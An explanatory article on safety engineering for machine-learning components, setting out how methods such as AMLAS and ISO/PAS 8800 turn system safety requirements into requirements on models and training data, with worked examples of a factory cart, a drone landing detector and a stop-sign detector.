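# Deriving data requirements from safety requirements for machine-learning components

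## Safety requirements, learned components and their data

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a larger system that contains a model learned from data, together with the processing that prepares the model's input and handles its output. Cars use such components to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in X-rays. Engineers use machine learning mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules. This is awkward for safety engineering, which has long relied on writing down what software must do and then checking that the software does it. For a learned component, the examples in the dataset serve much of the purpose of the written specification.

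In some safety methods, developers derive requirements for the dataset itself from what the whole system must do to be safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out one such method from the University of York. AMLAS has since been used in healthcare, driving and aerospace.

### From a hazard to a component

In an invented example, a driverless cart carries parcels around a factory yard at up to 2 metres per second. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as the cart heading for a person when it can no longer stop in time. A system safety requirement states what the whole system must or must not do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. For example, the cart might be required to stop at least 1 metre short of a person standing in its path. How much risk is acceptable is a separate judgement,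 which Hawkins and colleagues also want written into the requirements. They suggest taking it from a comparable existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting.

No single part of the cart can meet that requirement, so the engineers allocate shares of it to several parts. If the brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s² and the electronics take half a second to react, the cart travels 1 metre before braking begins and another metre while braking ($v^2/2a = 4/4$). With the 1-metre gap added, the person detector has to report someone while they are still 3 metres away.

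That is the detector's allocated requirement. It contains nothing specific to neural networks or pixels, and it would be the same if the detector were a laser scanner with hand-written code. However, the allocation depends on the rest of the design. If the cart had both a camera and a scanner watching the same path, the learned component could have a less demanding requirement.

### What makes a requirement good

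The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes a common reference for wording requirements, the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023). Four of the qualities it describes matter most here. A requirement is unambiguous if its intended readers can interpret it in only one way, and singular if it states one capability or constraint. It is feasible if developers can meet it within their limits of cost, time, technology and law, at acceptable risk. It is verifiable if its wording lets someone show, to the approving authority's satisfaction, that the product meets it. Safety engineers also want requirements to be traceable, with documented links from each one up to its reason and down to whatever implements and tests it.

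"The detector shall recognise people and obstacles at a sufficient distance where possible" is a bad requirement for the cart. INCOSE lists "sufficient" among the vague words to avoid and "where possible" among the escape clauses. The sentence also combines two requirements, since a detector could pass on people and fail on obstacles, or the reverse. "The detector shall report each person standing in the cart's path before the distance falls to 3 metres" is much better, and a tester could test against it. It is still not feasible for a learned detector, which will eventually miss someone. The requirement must therefore state a permitted miss rate, and someone must defend that rate.

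INCOSE's list of vague adjectives also includes "relevant". Relevance is one of the four properties that data requirements should cover under AMLAS, so those requirements need to specify what counts as relevant.

### Specifying and checking conventional software

Suppose first that the detector is ordinary software reading a laser scanner. Developers refine the allocated requirement into software requirements (for example, the program must set a stop signal within 50 milliseconds of any echo from closer than 3 metres), then into a design, then into code. They write at least one test for each requirement, and they record what each requirement, design element, piece of code and test was derived from.

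NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires managers of the more critical software projects to link software requirements to the higher-level requirements and hazards behind them, and to design components, tests and known defects. They must also link design components to code.

The links run both ways because each direction catches a different mistake. If the team follows a requirement to an empty cell in the table, something was never built or never tested. Tracing back from the code can uncover what NASA calls an "orphan", a piece of code with no requirement above it. The team then decides whether the code is necessary and, if it is, adds the missing requirement.

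Links also help when something changes. If the factory raises the cart's top speed to 3 metres per second, the 3-metre figure becomes 4.75 metres, and engineers can follow the links to every design element, line of code and test that relied on the old figure.

Passing all the tests means little if the tests leave parts of the code unrun. Structural coverage is the measure of this: a tool records which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the analysis either shows that the tests are adequate or yields the data for improving them. (DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software.)

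NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage for safety-critical code. Among other things, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA's example is an emergency brake that fires if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. Three tests are enough. The brake fires when the reading is high and the override is off, but not when testers lower only the reading or turn on only the override. Testing every combination would take four tests. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while the NASA criterion can need as few as 11.

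All of this relies on the behaviour of hand-written code sitting in branches that somebody wrote for a reason.

### Learning from examples

Now put a camera and a neural network in place of the scanner. In supervised learning, developers collect examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ that gives the right answer. For the cart these would be a camera image and marks showing where the people are. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal account of AMLAS, describe the task as follows: some unknown function $f$ connects inputs to labels, and learning means finding a function $h$ that approximates it. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $\theta$. Training typically adjusts them to make the average loss small:

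$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer on one example is from the label. A single high-definition colour frame holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, so no dataset comes close to covering the possible inputs. Developers want the network to generalise, meaning to give correct answers on images that were not in its training data, and they estimate how well it does this by testing it on examples held out from training.

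The 3-metre requirement does not appear in that formula, so it can affect the network only through choices the developers make, chiefly the examples, the labels and the loss. If no image shows a person crouching to tie a shoelace, no term in the sum penalises the network for missing such a person, and its output in that case is a by-product of fitting the other images. If the labellers missed everyone standing in shadow, training pushes the network to miss them too.

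A reviewer also cannot find the requirement in the finished product. The network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and would look much the same for another task, such as reading number plates. Processing one image runs nearly every line, so a single test would give almost complete code coverage. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but a learning algorithm set them automatically, and each one typically affects the answers to many different images.

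*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that developers cannot achieve the traceability objectives of the aviation software standard DO-178C for an ML model. The paper finds that developers can avoid this problem at Level D, the category for software whose failure has only minor effects, because the standard's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

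*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the break to networks being non-deterministic, which seems mistaken, because a trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Its observation that a requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights is more convincing. There is no intermediate design to read and check between the sentence about 3 metres and the millions of weights.

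The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that "ML components are specified by their training data." ML practitioners mostly assume that the data already exist, but a safety engineer has to set requirements for collecting the data and for their quality. The report's list of research gaps begins with the need for better tools for setting these requirements.

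### Operating conditions and the safety case

Engineers must define where the system will work before they can decide what the data should contain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which they design the system, such as road types, weather and time of day. The cart's ODD might be paved paths inside the fence, by day or under the yard lights, in dry weather or rain, with no snow. A dataset for this cart therefore needs to include rain at night but not snow.

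A good ODD is hard to write. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its ML part, and expects developers to use that ODD in managing their data. The agency sets out properties that both must have but offers no format or method for writing the descriptions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) still counts defining the domains, and tracing from them to the neural network, as a key challenge. For driving, Paterson and colleagues say that engineers can derive appropriate behaviour only from a complete ODD, and that researchers are still working on how to show that an ODD is complete.

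A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language. The top of the tree is a claim, for instance that the person detector meets its allocated requirement in the yard. Engineers use a stated strategy to split this claim into smaller ones, and continue until each of the smallest claims is supported by a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Beside the claims, they record the context (for the cart, its ODD and its architecture), their assumptions, and their reasons for arguing this way.

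AMLAS supplies a template tree for each of its stages, with blanks in curly brackets for developers to fill in. The first template assumes that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If the cart's brakes fade in the wet and 3 metres is too short, every step of the AMLAS argument can be sound and the cart can still run people over. Hawkins and colleagues accept this and leave the assumption to be defended in the safety case for the whole system.

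### The stages, datasets and scope of AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. In ML safety assurance scoping, engineers define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements allocated to it. In ML safety requirements assurance, they translate those into requirements on the model that a developer can train and test against. In the third stage, data management, developers derive data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance from the ML safety requirements, then gather and check the data. Model learning, model verification and model deployment follow. Teams return to earlier stages as often as they need to. For example, if a model does badly on images with bright sunlight, the team may return to data management to collect more of them.

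The data management stage produces three datasets. Developers use the development data to build the model; these data include what ML practitioners call the training set and the validation set. (Safety engineers often use "validation" to mean checking that requirements are the right ones, and the clash causes confusion.) Developers use the internal test data to judge candidate models on examples that those models did not learn from. Developers do not see the verification data until they consider a model fit for release.

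A team needs two held-out sets, one for choosing a model and one for estimating its error rate, because the model that does best on the first set may have done so partly by chance. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. The measured error rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the models erred independently, the lowest of the 20 measured rates would be a little under 4 per cent, but that model would still get about 5 per cent of fresh images wrong. Models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

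Hawkins and colleagues give another reason for keeping verification data from developers. Developers who see a failing image can produce a model that gets that image right but still fails on similar ones. Unlike developers, the people who gather verification data try to break the model with difficult but realistic cases. According to Paterson and colleagues, these data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete.

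The method mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a collected dataset before it goes into service. The 2025 account keeps this scope and the six stages but changes the deployment stage. Developers now first log their assumptions about hardware, software and inputs, then check the hardware and software against the log. The account also states explicitly that the method is mainly for conventional models, such as the convolutional networks common in image classification, and not for generative ones such as large language models.

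Hawkins and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, might benefit from the AMLAS guidance, and a clinical project applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. But Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), also from York, judge in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that AMLAS does not directly apply to such systems, whose experience comes from acting in an environment or a simulator. Their adaptation keeps the four data properties and replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

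Published applications to supervised models, including a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a satellite-based wildfire alert, offer some evidence that teams can follow the method to completion. Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating it in 2025, and one of the questions they left open was how to justify, from a safety perspective, the data properties that AMLAS requires.

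## What a data requirement is

A data requirement states a property that a particular dataset must have for developers to build or test a model that meets its ML safety requirements. It comes from either one of those safety requirements or an analysis of how the data could be inadequate. It must be possible for the dataset to fail the requirement. Other statements about models and data can look similar, as these examples for the factory cart show.

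| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Data requirement | The development data shall contain at least 500 images of a person within 3 metres of the camera, at night and in rain. |
| ML safety requirement | The model shall miss no more than 1 in 100 people within 3 metres, in any lighting and weather in the ODD. |
| Data-quality measurement | Checkers found 14 wrong labels in a random sample of 700. |
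| Description written after collection | The dataset contains 42,000 images from March to June, 6 per cent of them in rain. |

An ML safety requirement concerns what the model does, so a model can violate it even when the data are exactly as specified. A measured error rate of 2 per cent can't be judged good or bad until someone has worked out what rate the detector can tolerate. A description of a dataset is true whatever the dataset contains, so if a team copies it into a requirements document and adds "shall", the dataset will pass automatically and the team will learn nothing from the check.

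A team can write proper data requirements even after the data have been collected, provided it derives them from what the model must do and accepts that the data may not meet them. This matters because teams often reuse data that somebody else collected years ago.

### Training data as low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, made the bolder claim in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019) that the training data themselves capture the requirements. Their argument starts from conventional safety software, where engineers write requirements at two levels. High-level requirements specify what the software must do, and low-level requirements specify how, often in formulae or pseudo-code that leave the programmer little to interpret.

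Nobody writes low-level requirements for a learned component. According to Banks and Ashmore, engineers who can specify the exact behaviour they want arguably should not use machine learning for a safety-related task. The training data, together with the learning algorithm and the network's structure, determines how the trained network behaves, as low-level requirements do for ordinary software. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements, and conclude that assessors should put the data through equivalent checks.

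The aviation standard DO-178C has seven checks on low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore turned them into nine areas where an assessor needs confidence in the data, and illustrated most of these with a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on rough ground. A network classifies the drone as in air, on approach, landing or landed, using acceleration, airspeed and height measured by a laser altimeter.

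| The training data should… | DO-178C check on low-level requirements | In the landing detector |
|---|---|---|
| relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct | Easy to show for real landings, harder for synthetic ones |
| contain no bias | algorithmically correct | The recording flights met limited weather, and a data-generating tool amplifies the skew |
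| be sufficient | compliant with high-level requirements | Sparse conditions may restrict where the drone can fly |
| be correct in form and meaning | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct | Values have the right structure and range, and no attacker has altered samples |
| address normal and robustness behaviour | compliant with high-level requirements | The altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing |
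| be self-consistent | accurate and consistent | A smooth landing in the wet looks like flight |
| conform to standards | conforming to standards | As for conventional software |
| be compatible with the target computer | compatible with the target computer | As for conventional software |
| be verifiable | verifiable | As for conventional software, though direct verification may be impossible |

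In the smooth landing case, spurious reflections can make the laser read too high, and a gentle touchdown barely registers on the accelerometers. The sample is correctly labelled "landing", but its numbers resemble flight, so relabelling would not help. Banks and Ashmore suggest adding another sensor, which shows that a data review can lead to a hardware change.

They infer from the mapping that all nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. This inference is weak because the mapping shows that at least one area covers each DO-178C check, which would still be true without the area on bias, since two other areas also cover algorithmic correctness. There are good reasons to worry about bias, but the mapping doesn't show that the area on bias is necessary.

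A bigger problem with the central analogy is that a low-level requirement covers every input that meets its condition, whereas a training example fixes the desired answer for a single input and leaves the rest to the learning algorithm. Two networks can fit the same examples perfectly and classify a new image differently. Also, if the data are themselves the requirements, a mislabelled image is a requirement to make a mistake. Judging the label wrong requires a standard outside the data. Banks and Ashmore's high-level requirement provides one, but it is a single sentence about classifying landing status and gives little guidance on which landings to record.

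In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues agree that data encode the requirements the model will embody, but they want developers to specify in writing what the data must be like and then check the data against that specification. Paterson and colleagues describe the data requirements themselves as an encoding of the ML safety requirements.

"Encoding" seems too strong a word for this. In their worked example, a stop-sign detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 over listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. (Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes.) From this they derive five data requirements:

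- The images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
- All the road signs are ones found on UK roads.
- Each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it.
- Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples.
- The samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions.

The requirement on combinations reuses the list of conditions. None of the five sentences includes the figure of 0.90, and it cannot be worked out from them. They are better understood as properties that the developers believe a dataset must have for a model to have a good chance of reaching 0.90.

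### From requirements to an argument in AMLAS

In the data stage of AMLAS, developers first write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. They draw especially on the ML safety requirements that describe the environment, and they also state what they assume about that environment.

Along with the requirements, the team writes a justification report, in which they must explain why data with these characteristics would make it possible to develop a model that meets the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to take expert review and statistical analysis. For the cart, the team would need to justify the figure of 500 images at night in rain. They might train trial models on 100, 200 and 400 such images and show that the miss rate levels off before 500.

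Developers then generate the development, internal test and verification data through collection, preprocessing and augmentation. Preprocessing includes adding labels, rescaling pixel values and dealing with missing entries. Augmentation adds samples that would be too dangerous or expensive to collect, by altering existing ones or using a simulator. An ML safety requirement sometimes leads directly to an augmentation step. If a cancer classifier must still work on chest X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees, developers can rotate every image in 1-degree steps in both directions, which gives 30 extra copies of each.

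Many different datasets could meet the same requirements, so AMLAS also calls for a log of the decisions that produced the one used. For example, if many patient records lack a blood pressure reading and the developers estimate the missing values from age, the log should contain that decision and the reason it is acceptable for this system. If an experimental version of a vehicle recorded the video, the log should contain the assumption that its different handling did not affect the footage. These entries are a good place for an assessor to start looking for weak points.

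In the next activity, developers check all three datasets against the requirements and must justify any discrepancy they find. AMLAS calls this validation, although many safety engineers would call it verification, since it compares a product with its written specification. Some discrepancies are hard to avoid. For example, a driving dataset should include a small child crossing in front of a fast car, but nobody can reasonably stage that. Allowing justified gaps is realistic, but it means that passing the check can mean much less for one project than for another.

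Finally, developers fill in the argument template. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and two claims support it:

- The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to create a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report.
- The datasets satisfy the data requirements. The evidence is the set of validation results for each of the four properties, read in the context of the generation log.

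A team can succeed at either one and fail at the other. If the cart's developers have 620 images of people at night in rain, they satisfy the requirement for 500. But if everyone in those images is standing upright, the detector may still miss a person who is crouching. The fault would be in the requirements, which don't cover posture, and adding another thousand images of upright people would not help. With only 480 images, the dataset would fail its requirement, though a model trained on it might still work well.

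Hawkins and colleagues also make only a modest claim about sufficiency. They accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so they ask only that the requirements make one possible. This claim is difficult to refute because developers can blame an unsafe model on its training instead of its data. Only evidence from trained models can show whether meeting the requirements was enough.

The template asks developers to show that all three datasets satisfy the data requirements, but Paterson and colleagues exempt verification data from the balance and completeness requirements. Each requirement therefore needs to name the datasets it applies to.

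### Are four properties enough?

The four properties come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of assurance methods. According to the survey, an assessor judges completeness by comparing the dataset with the domain where the system will operate, and balance by looking only at the dataset, for example by counting the samples in each class. The survey associates relevance with validation, because relevance concerns behaviour in the real world, and the other three properties with verification.

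Paterson and colleagues explain that the properties came from a review of the existing literature. The list therefore reflects what researchers had written about by 2019 rather than an analysis of all the ways that data can make a system unsafe. AMLAS makes some allowance for this, since its argument template requires developers to justify the types of data requirement they have considered.

The car industry has a longer list in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) write in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* that ISO/PAS 8800's dataset safety properties include accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They add that some applications will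 need further properties.

Most of the nine fit in AMLAS. Accuracy and correctness belong under its accuracy heading, and representativeness overlaps heavily with relevance. One natural concern under temporality is outdated data, which would be a relevance problem. The 2019 survey counts configuration management and the correctness of data-collection software as part of accuracy, so accuracy also covers much of integrity. Traceability and verifiability depend largely on good records, which AMLAS requires separately.

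Independence does not fit because it concerns more than one dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues explain it as preventing information from leaking between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. If the cart's camera records 10 frames per second while the cart moves at 2 metres per second, successive frames are 20 centimetres apart and look almost identical. If developers shuffle the frames and set aside a random 20 per cent for internal testing, about 96 per cent of the test frames ($1 - 0.2^2$) will have at least one immediate neighbour in the development data. The test would then overstate the model's performance, even if each dataset were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

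None of the four properties covers this because each describes a single dataset. A requirement for independence has to mention two datasets, such as "No recording session shall contribute images to both the development data and the verification data."

The problem occurs in practice. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training, validation and test sets include the same locations. When researchers split the data by geography instead, the measured performance of map-building models dropped significantly. Abbaspour and colleagues also assessed nine datasets, simulators, tools and studies against the nine properties, and credited only a study of leakage with explicitly addressing independence.

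AMLAS requires that the verification data be hidden from developers. This stops people from passing information along, but two teams that never speak to each other can still film the same guard in the same yard in the same week. The 2019 survey discusses leakage under relevance, but there the term means that training data contain information the system will not have in use. For example, a patient identifier might have distinctive values for people who already have a diagnosis. A team following AMLAS should probably add independence as a fifth heading.

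The ISO list does not name balance, and representativeness may be a poor substitute for it. If one frame in a thousand shows a person within 3 metres, a representative dataset of 40,000 frames has only 40 such frames to learn from.

### Starting from how a dataset could fail

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as in AMLAS, developers derive dataset requirements from requirements on the model, which the standard calls AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), those AI safety requirements can come from two kinds of safety work. Functional safety deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough, such as when a detector misses people in fog.

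Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that the standard also requires developers to perform safety analyses to find dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must address the insufficiencies that could violate an AI safety requirement, and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate them. Developers must also keep each dataset requirement traceable to the AI safety requirements.

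Developing data requirements is part of the dataset lifecycle set out by ISO, which consists of safety analysis, requirements development, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Design means planning what data to collect or generate, and implementation means preparing and labelling it. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the standard recommends safety analysis during requirements development, design and implementation, so a team may write a new requirement after labelling has begun. Maintenance continues after deployment, as conditions change and the data become outdated.

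Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods of analysis:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each part of a plan and applies guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to imagine how reality could deviate from it.
- In fault tree analysis, the team starts with an unwanted event, such as the cart hitting someone, and works back through possible causes until it reaches, say, a lack of images of people crouching.
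- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. The team asks how each step in making the dataset could go wrong and what would follow. A labeller might skip people in shadow, for instance.
- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as retraining the detector on old footage after the factory has changed its lights.

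Fault trees need an already identified hazard, and FMEA can miss problems caused by interacting failures. HAZOP and STPA search more widely but depend heavily on experts, and STPA tends to produce more scenarios than a team can easily prioritise. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining all four, but their comparison is qualitative, so it offers little help to a team that can use only one. HAZOP is also applied to data outside the automotive field. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), for example, includes HAZOP guidewords in its data safety guidance.

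As an example, the cart team applies "Less" to its plan to collect images of people within 3 metres at night. The deviation is that the dataset contains fewer of these images than planned. A plausible cause is that the recording crew works from eight to five and sees darkness only on a few winter afternoons. If only 2 per cent of the images of people are taken at night, those images have little weight in training, and the network can do badly at night without much effect on its average loss.

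The overall test score might not reveal the problem. If the detector misses 0.5 per cent of people by day and 20 per cent at night, a test set with the same 2 per cent share of night images gives a miss rate of

$$0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 20\% = 0.89\%,$$

which is below the permitted 1 in 100. At night the detector is 20 times worse than that limit.

To prevent the deviation, the team could require one recording shift in three to take place after dark. To make sure that testers notice any remaining weakness, it could add: "The internal test data shall contain at least 300 images of a person within 3 metres at night, each from a different encounter." A detector that misses 1 per cent of people has only about a 5 per cent chance of missing no one in 300 independent images ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$), so a test with no misses is fairly strong evidence that the true miss rate is below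 1 per cent. The images must come from different encounters because 300 consecutive frames of one guard amount to little more than a single trial. HAZOP shows that the development data needs more night images, but not how many. The team would have to find the number by training trial models.

A careful team might have written a night-time requirement anyway, since night is in the cart's ODD. HAZOP is more valuable for finding gaps that no list of operating conditions would reveal. For example, the team might apply "Less" to the variety of people and realise that the only people in the yard after hours are two guards in reflective jackets. A network trained on images of them could learn to detect the reflective strips and miss a visitor in a dark coat. To counter this, the team would require night images of people in ordinary clothes.

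Published examples do not yet show the two approaches working together well. Hawkins reuses the stop-sign detector and derives essentially the same five data requirements from the ML safety requirements without a safety analysis of the dataset, though he warns that the example leaves out parts of the standard. Abbaspour and colleagues offer sample requirements that are easy to check, such as a test set of at least 2,200 real-world frames and at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. Reviewers in their case study confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the supporting calculation is missing, so a checker can verify that the dataset has 10,000 images but not whether that is enough.

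### Data quality requirements in aviation

European aviation guidance usually calls these "data quality requirements". In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's publications list 72 objectives for approving ML-based systems, and that the agency wants developers to use the ODD when managing their data. Rabe's doctoral project, which he presented in 2026, aims to derive dataset requirements from the ODD more formally. He proposes to describe the ODD as a set of scenarios, match each data point to the scenarios it illustrates, and then check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution is fair. He had not yet done the main evaluation on public driving datasets.

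*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an ODD by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often different values occur. The paper describes this approach as one of the cornerstones of joint guidance on developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still preparing in 2023. The parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of the system. System health is easy to overlook. If a model has to keep working after a sensor fails, the data must include cases of sensor failure.

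In their example, an ML component works during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The surrounding component must handle the lower airfields in some other way. Here a shortage of data changes the model's requirements, whereas data requirements are usually derived from them. The speed limit has a different flaw, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Unless the design excludes those aircraft, a requirement is missing, and the engineers may learn of it only in service.

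Kaakai and colleagues also sort data by their position relative to the ODD. The model must generalise across nominal data, which lie in the ODD's interior, and must behave correctly at the edges and at any corners that belong to the intended function. Outliers lie outside the ODD, and the surrounding component should detect them before they reach the model.

The most awkward category is erroneous data that fall inside the ODD and look normal, called inliers. For example, someone might enter an altitude of 3,000 metres, or about 9,800 feet, as 3,000 feet. A check that every altitude lies between 0 and 15,000 feet would accept the wrong value. To catch it, a data requirement has to do more than set a permitted range, for instance by requiring each recorded altitude to agree with a second source to within 100 feet.

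## From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Before a team can write data requirements, it has to turn the component's allocated safety requirement into requirements on the model. AMLAS calls for performance requirements, which specify how well the model must perform, and robustness requirements, which specify the conditions over which it must maintain that performance. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, observe that AMLAS offers no detailed method for this step, so developers must learn it mostly from worked examples.

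Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a formula from requirements engineering that suggests a way of testing such examples:

$$D, S \models R$$

If the assumptions about the environment ($D$) are true and the component meets its specification ($S$), then the system meets the requirement ($R$). One can test a derivation by trying to imagine a component that meets the lower-level requirement while the system breaks the higher-level one. If the assumptions don't rule that component out, the derivation has a gap.

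### Stop signs

Paterson and colleagues consider a car that could miss a stop sign and drive into a junction. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives a permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the engineers also work out in how many frames the detector must report it. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away detection must begin. The detector ends up with three requirements:

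- It detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- In each frame, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of reporting a stop sign on the route where there is none.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Neither Paterson and colleagues nor Hawkins, who reuses the example, gives the number of acceptable misses, the number of signs or the frame rate, so readers cannot recompute the 95 per cent figure.

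If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the car approaches at 30 mph, the car covers the 80 metres in 6 seconds and the detector processes about 180 frames of the sign. Missing nine of them, or 5 per cent, would do no harm if the misses were scattered. But if testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could score 95 per cent by finding 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames and the twentieth in none. The car would then drive through one stop sign in 20. The word "any" suggests that the limit applies to each sign separately, but the requirement should state this explicitly.

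At 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent chance of a false detection per frame means a false stop sign about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if later software discards isolated detections. If the software requires three detections in a row, and false detections are independent of each other, it will accept a false sign about once in nine hours. But Paterson and colleagues give trees and advertising boards as examples of objects the detector might mistake for stop signs. A board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so false detections are probably not independent.

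Hawkins rewords this requirement so that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames. But a tester could read the sentence as forbidding only a false-detection rate above 99 per cent, and would then pass a detector that wrongly reported a sign in 98 frames out of 100.

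### Three requirements in one score

Paterson and colleagues next replace all three requirements with a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. The detector draws boxes and gives each one a class and a confidence. To calculate the score, testers first compare each box with the labelled one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

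Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. If testers accept boxes of lower and lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over all classes, and sometimes also over several IoU thresholds. A model that detects only stop signs has one class.

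Paterson and colleagues use the score to combine the three requirements because it depends on misses, false alarms and box position. But a detector can reach 0.90 and still fail any one of the requirements.

A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that. Its average precision is therefore exactly 0.90. It passes the average-precision requirement, although the original requirement was to find 95 per cent of the signs.

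Suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. A detector finds every real sign but also reports a sign in 20 of the frames without one, which is 2 per cent of them, twice the limit. Even if it gives those 20 false signs higher confidence scores than any real sign, its average precision is still about 0.92.

**Position.** Suppose the car judges a sign's distance from its apparent size. If the detector draws a box 10 per cent too wide and too tall around a sign 80 metres away, the car will estimate the distance as 73 metres. The error is 7 metres, but the IoU is $1/1.1^2 \approx 0.83$, well above 0.5. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the box's width must be accurate to about 1.5 per cent. For sideways errors, the IoU is stricter than it needs to be. If a sign is 75 centimetres wide and the box is the right size, moving the box sideways by more than 25 centimetres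 takes the IoU below 0.5.

Paterson and colleagues do propose a check on position. Developers would calculate distances from the images and show that any box that fails the IoU requirement also exceeds the 1.2-metre limit. This would show only that the IoU requirement is not needlessly strict. Developers need to show the converse, that every box the requirement accepts is within 1.2 metres, and the oversized box is a counterexample.

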